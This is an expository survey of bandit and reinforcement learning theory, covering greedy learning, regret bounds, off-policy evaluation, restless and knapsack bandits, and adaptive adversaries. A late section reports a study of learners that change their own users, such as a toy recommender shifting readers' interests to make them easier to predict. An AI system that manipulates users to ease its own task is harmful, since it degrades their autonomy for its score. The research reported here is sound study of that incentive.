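Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, tested how often greedy learning works on data not designed to satisfy these conditions. They used 525 datasets in which each example has one correct label, five in which it can have several, and three with graded costs. The data included medical records, gene expression and text. They treated each example as a context and each possible label as an action, and revealed to the learner only whether the chosen label was right. All the methods used linear models updated after every example.

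The greedy learner's four main competitors were ε-greedy, RegCB, Cover-NU and bagging. RegCB computes confidence bounds by regression and includes LinUCB as a special case. Cover-NU trains a set of policies to differ from one another and randomises among their choices. Bagging approximates Thompson sampling by training several policies on random resamples of the data.

The table gives the number of datasets on which the greedy learner did significantly better than each competitor, minus the number on which it did significantly worse. The first two rows cover 330 datasets that the researchers had not used to choose the methods' settings. The last two cover 530 datasets, using each method's best settings for each dataset. The researchers scored losses in two ways, either −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

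| Settings and losses | RegCB | Cover-NU | Bagging | ε-greedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed settings, −1 or 0 | −7 | +10 | +50 | +54 |
| Fixed settings, 0 or 1 | −64 | −17 | +36 | +52 |
| Best settings, −1 or 0 | −30 | −93 | −22 | +58 |
| Best settings, 0 or 1 | −124 | −150 | −75 | +5 |

With fixed settings and losses of −1 or 0, greedy learning came a close second to RegCB. This result depends on details unrelated to exploration. Switching to the other way of scoring, which describes the same task, raised RegCB's lead from 7 datasets to 64. The last two rows favour methods with more adjustable settings, and the greedy learner had few.

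Bietti and colleagues suggest that much of the exploration came from the variety of the contexts, perhaps with help from random tie-breaking and noise from updating the model after each example. Greedy learning did best on datasets where a learner with full feedback made few errors. On small datasets, greedy learning and RegCB sometimes had trouble finding good policies, while Cover-NU explored more efficiently from the start.

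The test was a pure contextual bandit problem. The researchers shuffled the examples, so contexts arrived in random order and no action could affect a later context. The best action for a given context also stayed the same over time. *RIE-Greedy* notes that earlier work warns that greedy learners can fail when conditions change. For instance, a greedy learner that has rightly abandoned a poor arm may not notice when the arm improves.

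Greedy learning also leaves logs that are useless for inverse propensity scoring, because it gives most actions zero probability. Cover-NU chooses randomly, so its logs can be used this way for the actions it sometimes takes.

### When one observation evaluates every action

In all these cases, the learner sees only the reward of the action it takes, so information about the other actions has to come from something else. In other problems, the learner can also tell what reward every other action would have given. Suppose a bakery buys loaves for 1 each in the morning, sells them for 3, and throws away the rest at night. If customers want seven loaves today, an order of five earns 10, an order of seven earns 14 and an order of ten earns 11. The bakery can work out all these figures whatever it ordered, so it never needs to choose an order just to gain information.

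Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, study this kind of problem. Their agent has its own state, such as its stock, and observes an outside process, such as demand, that its actions cannot influence. It knows the reward function and how its state changes given any action and outside event. The only unknown is how the outside process behaves.

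With a single step, as in the bakery, the problem is a bandit with full feedback. The greedy rule is to choose the action that would have earned the most on average over all past rounds. If the noise in the rewards has scale σ, its expected regret in round t is at most

σ√(2 ln A / (t − 1)).

Liang and colleagues give a bound of 2σ√((T − 1) ln A) on total regret over T rounds, although summing the per-round bounds gives a constant √2 times larger. Both bounds depend on the number of actions, A, only through its logarithm, whereas worst-case regret under bandit feedback is of order √(AT).

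The result extends to problems in which actions change the agent's own state. Suppose the shop sells tins, which it can keep for the next day. A large order today leaves more stock tomorrow, so the shop has to plan ahead. But it still learns as much about demand from one order as from another. It can estimate demand probabilities from its records, put them into the Bellman equation, and follow the resulting plan as if the estimates were exact. For K episodes of H steps and M possible states of the outside process, Liang and colleagues prove that the regret is at most of order H²M√K, up to logarithmic factors. The bound does not depend on the number of actions or stock levels. In their simulations, this method had lower regret than a version that made its estimates optimistic to encourage exploration.

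They also prove that the guarantee fails without this knowledge. If the reward function is unknown, a problem with one state and one step is an ordinary multi-armed bandit, where a greedy learner can get stuck on a worse action. The same can happen if the agent knows the rewards but not how its own state changes. Suppose each of two actions leads at random to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. One action reaches the better state with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5. The agent knows what each state is worth but not these probabilities, so it faces the same choice as in the example that opened this section.

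Liang and colleagues prove that every greedy algorithm fails on some problem without known rewards and transitions. They conclude that greedy learning needs this knowledge to work, which is a stronger claim than their proof supports. The doctor with two slopes, for example, does not know her reward function, yet greedy learning works well for her.

Whether an agent needs to plan and whether it needs to explore are therefore separate questions. The first depends on what its actions influence, and the second on what its feedback reveals:

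| | Each observation evaluates every action | The agent sees only the reward of its own action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions do not affect later states | Fresh bread: no planning, no exploration | Articles for one-time visitors: exploration but no planning |
| Actions affect later states | Tins that keep: planning but no exploration | Articles for returning readers: planning and exploration |

The right-hand column describes the general case, but varied contexts can sometimes replace deliberate exploration. A change in record-keeping can move a problem from the left-hand column to the right. If the bakery records sales instead of demand, then on a day when it sells all five loaves, it can't tell whether customers wanted five or eight. If it treats sales as demand, it will keep ordering five. To learn whether customers want more, it has to order more loaves than it would based on its estimates.

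## How much harder learning becomes when actions change future states

When actions change states, a learner may have to make many correct choices to reach the state it has to learn about. Suppose the news site earns a reward of 1 only when a new reader subscribes. At each of her first 20 visits, the site shows her one of two articles. The right one brings her back for the next visit, and the wrong one drives her away for good. If she sees the right article every time, she subscribes. The site does not know which articles are right.

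Foster and Rakhlin describe this kind of problem as a combination lock. If the site chooses articles at random, it gets a reader through H visits with probability 2^(−H), about one in a million for H = 20. The ε-greedy rule does not help because every article's observed average reward is zero until the first reader subscribes. If the 20 visits were instead 20 equally common contexts in a contextual bandit, each with its own immediate reward, random choices would try all 40 context-article pairs in about 170 visits on average.

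The site can do far better if it uses what it observes. When a reader leaves, the site learns which article was wrong at that visit and can show the next reader the other one. It then loses at most 20 readers, and 10 on average, before the first subscription. It must keep steering readers to the first visit where it does not know the right article, even though no reader has yet produced a reward. Optimistic algorithms do this by giving untried actions a high value, which the Bellman equation passes back to the actions that lead to them. Foster and Rakhlin prove that the regret of such a method grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps.

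Random play needs a million readers because it ignores the intermediate states. A learner that saw only whether each reader subscribed would do no better, since it would face a bandit problem with 2^20 arms, one for each sequence of articles. Foster and Rakhlin note that one can treat any episodic MDP as a bandit whose arms are policies, but that the MDP learner also sees the states and rewards within each episode.

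### Judging a new policy from old data

The same exponential growth appears when someone uses logged data to estimate how well a new policy would do. In a bandit problem, inverse propensity scoring corrects each reward for a single action. In an MDP, a reward may depend on all the earlier actions in the episode, so the correction has to cover the whole sequence. Under a policy π, the probability of a sequence is a product of action probabilities π(a | s) and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for the new policy π and the old policy b, so they cancel in the ratio. Each logged episode therefore gets the weight

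w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_H | s_H) / b(a_H | s_H)].

Suppose the old policy picked one of two articles at random, and the new policy always picks the same article in a given state. With one decision per episode, half the logged episodes match the new policy, and each gets a weight of 2. With 20 decisions, about one episode in a million matches and gets a weight of about a million, while the rest get a weight of zero. The estimate is still correct on average, but the variance of the weight rises from 1 to about a million. The variance grows more slowly if the policies are similar. If the old policy took the new policy's action 90 percent of the time, 12 percent of the 20-step episodes would match, each with a weight of about 8.

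This method, called importance weighting, ignores the fact that different episodes pass through the same states. In the earlier example, a reader is engaged or bored depending on the last article. In 10,000 visits with randomly chosen articles, each of the four combinations of mood and article occurs about 2,500 times. The site can estimate the rewards and transition probabilities for all four, then calculate what any policy would earn over any horizon. Importance weighting would instead treat the visits as 500 episodes of 20 visits each, and probably none would match the new policy throughout.

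A log of random play on the combination lock is inadequate even if we estimate transitions from it, because only about one logged reader in 500,000 reached the twentieth visit.

### A factor of √H

For problems with few enough states to learn about each one separately, the gap between worst-case bounds is much smaller than 2^H. Zanette and Brunskill compare two results for S states, A actions and T steps, with rewards of at most 1 per step. Contextual bandit algorithms can achieve regret of order √(SAT), up to logarithmic factors. For MDPs with episodes of H steps, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(HSAT). With H = 20, the second bound is about 4.5 times the first. Average regret per step falls as 1/√T, so an MDP learner needs 20 times as many steps to reach the same average.

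A simple construction explains the factor. *Improved regret bounds in tabular RL under local differential privacy* (2026), which studies learners that see users' data only after random noise has been added, builds an MDP that is identical to a contextual bandit with S − 2 contexts except that the rewards are H − 1 times as large. One can picture the two remaining states as a good one, which pays 1 at every later step of the episode, and a bad one, which pays 0. The first action determines which of the two the agent enters, and later actions make no difference. The agent then makes only K = T/H choices that matter, each with a stake of about H, so its regret is of order

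H × √(SAK) = H × √(SAT/H) = √(HSAT).

### Matching the bandit rate with an MDP algorithm

An engineer may not know whether a site's articles affect its readers' later behaviour. An MDP algorithm can handle either case, but if the articles have no such effect, its generality could make it perform much worse than a bandit algorithm. Zanette and Brunskill designed an MDP algorithm that avoids most of this loss in performance without requiring the user to specify the kind of problem.

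Their algorithm is optimistic and adds two bonuses to the estimated value of each action, one for uncertainty about the reward and one for uncertainty about the next state. The second bonus has to be larger if some possible next states are much more valuable than others. A cautious algorithm assumes that their values could differ by as much as the number of steps left, but Zanette and Brunskill estimate the difference from the data. In a contextual bandit with fresh draws, the true difference is at most 1, which follows from the Bellman equation given earlier. The estimated difference falls towards that level as contexts recur, and learning the transitions then adds little to the regret.

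In such a bandit, the algorithm's regret is at most of order

√(SAT) + S²AH²√H / √μ_min + SAH² / μ_min,

up to logarithmic factors, where μ_min is the probability of the rarest context. Only the first term grows with T, apart from logarithms, and it matches the bandit rate. In a general MDP, the leading term is H√(SAT).

The other two terms can exceed the first for a long time. With ten equally common contexts, two actions and H = 20, they add up to about 1.2 million if we ignore constants and logarithms. On the same basis, the bandit bound becomes tighter than the algorithm's general MDP bound only after about 54 million steps, and the first term exceeds the sum of the other two only after about 73 billion. The algorithm may adapt much sooner in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

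Zanette and Brunskill also examined the case where states have no effect on rewards, which makes the problem a multi-armed bandit. Their preliminary analysis of UCRL2, the optimistic MDP algorithm described earlier, gave regret √S times the bandit rate, because the algorithm learns about each state separately. They left open whether an MDP algorithm could avoid this by grouping states that behave alike.

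### Removing the horizon from the bound

In the construction behind the √(HSAT) bound, more reward depends on a single choice when the episode is longer. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits*, asked whether long episodes are harder to learn from when the reward at stake stays the same. They capped the total reward of an episode at 1, so a whole episode is worth as much as one bandit decision.

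Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal had conjectured in 2018 that regret would still have to grow as √(HSAK) over K episodes. A result from 2020 refuted this, but the algorithm behind it takes exponential computing time. Zhang, Ji and Du found an efficient algorithm with regret of order

√(SAK) + S²A,

up to logarithmic factors, one of which involves H. The first term is the contextual bandit rate, with episodes in place of decisions.

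A longer episode spreads the same amount of randomness over more steps. After each step, the agent can revise its expectation of the episode's total reward. If it knows the true values, each revision is zero on average given what came before, so the variances of the revisions add up to the variance of the total. A total between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, however many steps there are. The algorithm's bonuses depend on estimates of these variances, so they don't have to allow for a large revision at every step.

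The combination lock satisfies the cap because each reader brings in at most one subscription. It has two actions and 22 states: one for each of the 20 visits, one for readers who have left and one for readers who have subscribed. S²A is therefore 968. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee limits the initial loss to about 1,000 readers, compared with a million for random play. A longer lock is still harder to learn, mainly because it has more states.

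Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, removed the remaining logarithm of H. Their regret bound is of order

√(SAK) + S⁸A³,

up to logarithms of S, A, K and the allowed probability of failure. The logarithm of H had come from requiring one set of transition estimates to be accurate for H different sets of state values, one for each number of steps left. But when rewards are never negative, having fewer steps left can only lower a state's value or leave it the same. If one rounds every value down to a multiple of ε, the list of S rounded values can change at most S/ε times over the episode, whatever its length. The full proof uses a more careful form of rounding, because simple rounding can inflate the variance.

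The improvement is mainly of theoretical interest so far. With ten states and two actions, S²A is 200, while S⁸A³ is 800 million. An episode can lose at most 1, so the new bound is uninformative for the first 800 million episodes. For H = 20, the earlier bound is stronger at any realistic number of episodes. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the initial loss can be eliminated. If it can, MDPs of this kind would be no harder to learn than contextual bandits in the worst case, up to logarithms. A lower bound that grew faster than SA would prove that MDPs need more data at the start.

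### Steps or episodes

The √(HSAT) lower bound and the √(SAK) upper bound are consistent, but they scale rewards differently. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, the total for an episode can reach H. Dividing all rewards by H limits that total to 1, and the regret is then of order √(SAK) once K is large. Multiplying by H to restore the original scale gives H√(SAK), which equals √(HSAT) because K = T/H.

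Suppose 50,000 readers each visit a site 20 times, with ten states and two articles. The figures below omit constants, logarithms and initial losses.

| Problem | Choices by the site | Largest possible reward | Regret | Regret as a share of the largest reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contextual bandit, one choice per reader | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Contextual bandit, one choice per visit | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 4,500 | 0.45% |
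| MDP, 20 visits per reader | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2% |

Learning the MDP takes as many readers as learning a bandit with one choice per reader, but 20 times as many visits as learning a bandit with one choice per visit. The second comparison is the relevant one for a site deciding whether to treat its visits as separate. Each visit is a complete trial if articles do not affect later visits, but if they do, the site may need to follow a reader through all 20 visits to see the full result of its first choice.

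### Dynamics that change from step to step

The √(SAK) rate also requires the rewards and transition probabilities to stay the same throughout an episode. The site can then use what it learns about engaged readers on their second visit to predict how they will behave on their tenth. If readers respond differently at each visit, the site has to learn about SH combinations of state and visit. Replacing S with SH gives √(HSAK), and Zhang, Ji and Du note that this extra factor of √H is unavoidable.

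*Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning* (2026) obtains regret of order √(SAH³K), up to logarithms, when the reward at each step is at most 1 and the available actions depend on a random context. Rescaling the rewards so that their total is at most 1 divides this bound by H, which gives √(HSAK) again. The bound has no separate burn-in term, so Zhou and colleagues' open question concerns only the faster rate for constant dynamics.

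Foster and Rakhlin also quote a lower bound of √(HSAT), but their T counts episodes and the total reward is at most 1. Their bound is therefore the √(HSAK) bound for changing dynamics, which is √H times the bandit rate even when counting by episodes.

### Too many states to learn separately

All these bounds grow with the number of states, which can be very large. If the site has 50 articles and the state records the last three a reader saw, there are 125,000 states. The initial loss S²A in the bound of Zhang, Ji and Du is then about 800 billion episodes.

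A contextual bandit learner can avoid this kind of growth by assuming that a class F contains the true reward function, which gives regret of order √(AT log|F|). Foster and Rakhlin show that the corresponding assumption is not enough in an MDP. They describe a class of two-action MDPs in which the learner knows that the true MDP is one of S candidates, but its regret over K episodes must still be at least of order √(min(S, 2^H) × K), unless that quantity exceeds K.

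A variant of the combination lock shows how this can happen. Suppose readers always come back, and each of the 2^20 (about a million) possible sequences of articles leads to its own final state. Readers subscribe half the time after every sequence except one, for which the rate is slightly higher. The site knows everything except which sequence that is. Trying one sequence reveals almost nothing about the others, and no reader leaves early to show that the site has made a mistake. Over 100 million readers, the lower bound on regret is about 10 million, ignoring constants. A contextual bandit with two actions and the same number of candidate reward functions has a regret bound of about 53,000.

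LinUCB has regret of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, when rewards are linear in d known features. The natural extension to MDPs assumes that the optimal action value Q(s, a) from the Bellman equation is linear in d features. In an MDP with a single step, Q is the immediate reward, so the two assumptions are the same.

The assumption is much less useful when an episode has many steps. A bandit learner gets a noisy measurement of the linear function every time it acts, but an MDP learner can measure Q(s, a) directly only if it acts optimally for the rest of the episode, which it has not yet learned to do.

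In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved that the number of samples needed can then grow exponentially with d or H, whichever gives the smaller number. This holds even if the learner has a simulator that returns a reward and a next state for any state and action it chooses. In their example, the best action's advantage over the others is exponentially small at the last step and grows towards the start of the episode.

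They also analysed the obvious method, which fits the values by least squares at the last step and works backwards. Errors can grow at every step, and the bound they give on the number of samples contains a factor of d^(H+1), where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps. For ten features, that factor is 100 with one step and 10^21 with 20 steps.

The difficulty depends on randomness. Weisz and colleagues note that if all rewards and transitions are deterministic, an earlier method takes at most d suboptimal actions over any number of episodes. In their example, only the reward at the last step is random.

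If the best action is always clearly better than the second best, the problem becomes easy with a simulator. A learner can start at the last step, identify the best actions there with near certainty, and then use them to measure the values one step earlier. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, proved that this gap is not enough for a learner that has to reach each state by acting. In their example, one unknown action is best in every ordinary state, and the rewards and transitions of the other actions don't depend on which action that is. The learner can identify it only by happening to choose it or by reaching the last step. There are exponentially many actions, and each step ends the useful part of the episode with probability at least one half. With 20 steps, at most about one episode in 500,000 reaches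 the last one.

These results describe how the amount of data needed grows with the size of the problem, and the growth may begin only in large problems. In Wang and colleagues' example, the number of actions is about e^(d/288), where d is the number of features. A million actions therefore requires about 4,000 features, and with fewer than 200 features there is only one action. The proof therefore does not show that linear problems of moderate size are hard.

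Learning can still take exponentially many samples when there are few actions. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz and Szepesvári, 2021) proves an exponential lower bound for learners with a simulator when the number of actions is of order min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)), where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps. For 10,000 features and 100 steps, that is about ten actions, ignoring constants. If the number of actions stays fixed as the problem grows, and the best achievable value of each state is linear in the features, the paper's planning algorithm needs only polynomially many samples.

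### Structure that makes large MDPs learnable

Stronger assumptions can restore guarantees that do not depend on the number of states. Foster and Rakhlin show that polynomially many samples are enough if the optimal action values and the optimal state values are both linear in known features. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) argues that finding a good policy in such MDPs with three actions can still take exponential computing time. The argument converts logical formulas into these MDPs and relies on a standard assumption about how hard the formulas are to solve.

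Another approach is to assume that the transition probabilities themselves are linear in the features. A learner can then estimate the effect of an action in a state it has never seen, much as LinUCB estimates a reward in a new context. For this case, Foster and Rakhlin describe an efficient optimistic algorithm whose regret depends on the number of features instead of the number of states.

The observed state can also be complicated while the process behind it is simple. Suppose the site records thousands of details about each visit, but a reader's response depends only on whether she is engaged or bored, and the details always reveal which. Foster and Rakhlin call this a block MDP. The site starts without a rule for inferring the mood from the details. But if it has a suitable class of candidate value functions that includes the true one, the amount of data it needs depends on the number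 of moods, actions and steps, and on the logarithm of the number of candidates. It does not grow with the number of possible records.

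## Where the bandit assumption fails

An action can change the state of the person who receives it, as when an article on the news site changes a reader's mood. Actions can also change the arms themselves, use up a limited supply, affect later rewards directly, or provoke a response from someone who has noticed a pattern. The remedy depends on what the action changes, and in several cases a modified bandit algorithm is enough.

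### Arms that wear out or recover

In the older literature that follows Gittins, an arm can have its own state, which changes only when the agent plays that arm. *Optimal Policies for Observing Time Series and Related Restless Bandit Problems* (2017) calls such problems "classical bandits". The state may be the agent's belief about the arm, as in the trial of a new drug, or something physical, such as the wear on a machine. In the terminology used here, a problem with a machine that wears out is an MDP, because actions change later states. The Gittins index still solves it under the conditions given earlier, provided the agent knows how each arm's state changes.

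A rested arm changes only when it is played, like a song that bores a listener after many plays. A restless arm changes at other times, like a news story that goes out of date. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) studies both kinds when rewards can only fall. If every arm is rested, an agent that knows the current rewards does best by playing the arm with the highest one, since any reward it passes up will still be there later. The same rule is optimal if every arm decays with time alone, because the agent's actions then do not affect the decay.

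The myopic policy, which always picks the option with the highest immediate reward, fails when some rewards fall with use and others fall with time. Suppose a song earns 1 for each of its first 50 plays and nothing afterwards, while a news bulletin earns 0.5 each time it is played in the first 50 rounds and nothing afterwards. Over 100 rounds, the myopic policy earns 50, because it plays the song for the first 50 rounds and the bulletin is worthless by then. Playing the bulletin for the first 50 rounds and the song for the next 50 earns 75.

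A learner that doesn't know whether the song will wear out cannot avoid the risk of a large loss. Suppose it plays the bulletin n times in the first 50 rounds. If the song never wears out, the learner loses n/2. If the song wears out after 50 plays, the learner earns at most 50 + n/2, which is at least 25 − n/2 less than the best policy earns. Whatever n is, one of these losses is at least 12.5. Seznec and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can guarantee regret below about T/8 over T rounds.

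When all the arms are of one kind, RAW-UCB has nearly the best possible regret without needing the kind as an input. For each arm, it computes an upper confidence bound from the last play, the last two plays, the last three, and so on, and uses the lowest of these bounds. Apart from noise, rewards never rise, so the average of an arm's past rewards is at least as high as its next reward. Each bound is therefore valid, and the lowest is the most informative.

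Many arms recover when they are not played. Peter Whittle's 1988 model of restless bandits covers such arms because it lets an arm change in one way when played and in another when rested. His index for an arm is the payment for resting it at which the agent would be indifferent between playing and resting.

For example, suppose a song earns 0.5 if it also played in the previous round, 0.8 after one round of rest, and 0.9 after two or more. With a payment of λ for each round of rest, playing it every round earns 0.5, and playing it every second round earns an average of (0.8 + λ)/2. These are equal at λ = 0.2, which is the song's index just after a play. Playing it every second round and playing it every third round earn the same average at λ = 0.6, which is its index after one round of rest. If the alternative is a programme that always earns 0.4, which lies between the two indices, the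 agent should alternate between the song and the programme, for an average of 0.6. A myopic policy plays the song every round, because 0.5 exceeds 0.4, and earns an average of 0.5.

With several restless arms, the index rule is only a heuristic. Niño-Mora (2023), in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, reports that finding the optimal policy is PSPACE-hard even when nothing is random. PSPACE-hardness is a stronger sign of intractability than NP-hardness. Whittle derived his index from an easier problem, in which the agent has to play a given number of arms per round on average rather than in every round. Weber and Weiss (1990), in *On an index policy for restless bandits*, showed that as the number of arms grows and the share played stays fixed, the best reward per arm approaches that of the easier problem.

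### Budgets and stock

A theatre has 500 tickets and expects 1,000 visitors to its website. At a price of 5, a visitor buys with probability 0.8, and at a price of 10 with probability 0.3. An ordinary bandit algorithm learns that the lower price earns more per visitor, 4 compared with 3. But at that price the tickets sell out after about 625 visitors and bring in 2,500. The higher price sells only 300 tickets but earns 3,000.

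Mixing the prices earns even more. Charging 10 to 600 visitors and 5 to the other 400 sells all 500 tickets, on average, and earns 3,400. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) gives a more extreme example with d arms, each using up its own resource. If there are B units of each resource, playing only one arm earns B, while rotating through all of them earns dB.

In the general model of Badanidiyuru and colleagues, each play yields a reward and consumes one or more resources, and the process stops when any resource runs out. The remaining stock is a state that actions change, so the optimal policy depends on it. They doubt that anyone can compute this policy efficiently, even with full knowledge of the arms. In their examples, however, a fixed mixture of arms is enough to outperform the best single arm.

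One of their algorithms, PrimalDualBwK, puts an internal cost on each resource and adjusts it over time. For the theatre, the right cost is 2 per ticket. The lower price then earns 4 − 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 per visitor after costs, and the higher price earns 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.4. Once the reward includes what a sale takes away from later visitors, the agent can again compare immediate rewards. The fatigue penalty that Trella and colleagues added to their toothbrushing app works the same way.

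With m arms, a smallest budget of B, and an optimal total reward of OPT, the algorithm's regret is of order

√(m · OPT) + OPT · √(m/B),

up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better by more than such factors. Rewards here are at most 1, so the theatre's optimum is about 340 in units of 10. The formula gives about 48, or 14 percent of the optimum. Part of the difficulty is that a trial at the wrong price uses up a ticket as well as a visitor.

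These results assume that the arms' rewards and consumption have fixed distributions. *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (2018) lets them change arbitrarily and shows that the best changing sequence of arms can then earn at least T/B² times as much as any algorithm, where T is the number of rounds and B is the budget. For a million rounds and a budget of 100, that is 100 times as much. The paper therefore compares its algorithms with a weaker benchmark, the best fixed mixture of arms.

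### Effects on later rewards

Suppose readers of a website click on articles of type A at 10 percent of visits and on type B at 8 percent, but each A lowers the chance of a click at the reader's next visit by 4 percentage points. If the site chooses at random at each visit, half of all visits follow an A, so A averages 8 percent and B 6 percent. The site concludes that A is better. Showing A every time, however, would give a click rate of 6 percent, while showing B every time would give 8 percent.

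This is called a carryover effect, and the site cannot detect the mistake by collecting more data of the same kind, because the recorded state omits the previous article. Adding that article turns the problem into an MDP that the site can solve, though the number of states grows quickly if the effect lasts for several visits.

Another remedy is to keep each reader on one type of article throughout the experiment, so that the comparison includes the carryover. Bottou and colleagues describe experiments on advertising systems that split users this way and typically run for a couple of months. These experiments still miss some effects, because advertisers change their bids according to the return they get. Every auction involves several advertisers, so controlling for both users and advertisers at once is probably impossible.

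A delayed reward is a smaller problem. If a purchase follows an advertisement by three days but depends on that advertisement alone, the agent still faces a bandit problem and only has to wait for its data. It is harder to handle a reward that several actions contribute to. Rohde (2024), in *Why the Shooting in the Dark Method Dominates Recommender Systems Practice*, argues that there is no correct way to divide such a reward among them. An advertisement that the user didn't click may have made her more likely to click later, or it may have tired her. Rohde considers it reasonable enough to credit a click to the recommendation that received it, but much less reasonable to credit sales or viewing time this way.

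### Customers and opponents who react

A shop charges a regular customer a high or a low price each day. She comes only if yesterday's price was low. When she comes, the shop earns 5 at the high price and 3 at the low one, so a learner that compares daily earnings will favour the high price. But if the shop always charges the high price, she stops coming and the shop earns nothing. Always charging the low price would earn 3 a day.

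Ordinary regret does not register this loss because, as on the news site, it takes the customer's actual behaviour as given. Since she stayed away, the low price would have earned nothing either, and the shop's regret is zero. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that lets her behaviour change too:

policy regret = max over a of E[total reward if the agent always plays a] − E[total reward the agent collects].

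The shop's policy regret is 3 a day. Policy regret and ordinary regret agree if the rewards do not depend on the agent's earlier actions. Otherwise, ordinary regret has no natural interpretation, according to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018). Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can lower its ordinary regret by making the alternatives look bad.

They also proved that no algorithm can keep policy regret small in every such problem. Any algorithm plays some arm y first with probability p > 0. Suppose that every later reward is 0 if the first action was y and 1 otherwise. An agent that always played another arm would get 1 in every later round, so the algorithm's policy regret is about pT. With two arms, y can be chosen so that p is at least 1/2, which means a loss of at least about 500 over 1,000 rounds. The ordinary regret is zero because all actions earn the same from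 the second round on.

The proof requires only an irreversible mistake that the agent could not have foreseen, not a hostile opponent. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) likewise attributes the difficulty of such problems to traps. It identifies conditions that limit the lasting harm of early mistakes. Under these conditions, one policy can eventually match the best long-run average reward in every environment of a countable class.

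Learning is also possible if the response depends only on the agent's last m actions. Arora and colleagues group the rounds into batches of length τ, play a single arm throughout each batch, and give the batch's average reward to an ordinary bandit algorithm. With batches of ten days, the shop's low price averages at least 2.7 a day and its high price at most 0.5, so the algorithm sees which is better. If its ordinary regret over J rounds is R(J), the policy regret is at most

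τ · R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

Longer batches reduce the second term, the regret from rounds in which the customer is still reacting to the previous batch, but they leave the algorithm fewer batches to learn from. If the algorithm's regret over J batches is of order √J, the best batch length is of order T^(1/3) and policy regret is of order T^(2/3). The method does not have to learn about each possible history of m actions, but its regret is measured only against policies that always play the same arm.

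Even a very simple dependence on the past can make this slower rate nearly unavoidable. Suppose that rewards can vary arbitrarily over time and the agent pays 1 whenever it changes arms, so the payoff depends only on the present and previous actions. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) proved that total losses must then be at least of order A^(1/3)T^(2/3)/log T for A arms. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, found the exact rate, which is

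A^(1/3)T^(2/3) / (log(2 + T/A))^(2/3)

as long as this is less than T. For two arms and a million rounds, this is about 5.6 times lower than the rate for playing one arm per batch, ignoring constants. Gan's algorithm changes arms up to four times within a batch, at random moments, and gives the most weight to rewards just before and after a change. Comparing neighbouring rounds removes much of the variation that affects both arms alike, so each paid switch yields more information.

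### Learners that change their own users

A system that predicts what users will click can become more accurate by modelling its users better or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when learning algorithms cause such changes in their own inputs, which they call auto-induced distributional shift. They were interested in learners that are supposed to be myopic and so should have no incentive to cause these changes.

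One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting | Reward for cooperating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next reward by 1. A myopic learner should therefore defect, so cooperation in this test is a sign that the learner is exploiting its influence on the future.

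Ordinary policy-gradient learners with a discount factor of zero almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although each still learned only from immediate rewards. Cooperating led to better states later, so cooperators scored higher and were copied more often. A second test, in which a poor prediction made a later target easier to predict, gave similar results.

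Like population-based training, Q-learning can lead to cooperation. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience. With a discount factor of zero and random exploration in 10 percent of rounds, it cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. The learner tends to repeat its previous action, so it mostly observes each action's reward after having just taken that same action. Its estimates for cooperation and defection can then be nearly equal. If the state had included the learner's previous action, its estimates would have shown that defection earns more whichever action came before.

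Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which showing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and users become more likely to return when the top article matches their interests. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy exceeded 60 percent. The researchers built the influence on users into the simulation, so the result concerns how training methods exploit such an influence, not how strong it is among real readers.

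The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner between copies of the environment, so that another learner benefits from any change it causes. This brought cooperation close to its normal level in most versions of the dilemma but did not work well in the news recommender.

### When the policy itself affects rewards

In the shop, the customer reacts to what the shop has done, but people sometimes react to what an agent is likely to do. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that experiments by choosing at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which style it is using, so the experiment may favour careful driving. But once everyone knows that such cars are always careful, other drivers may cut them off more often, making careful driving slower and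 less safe than it was in the experiment.

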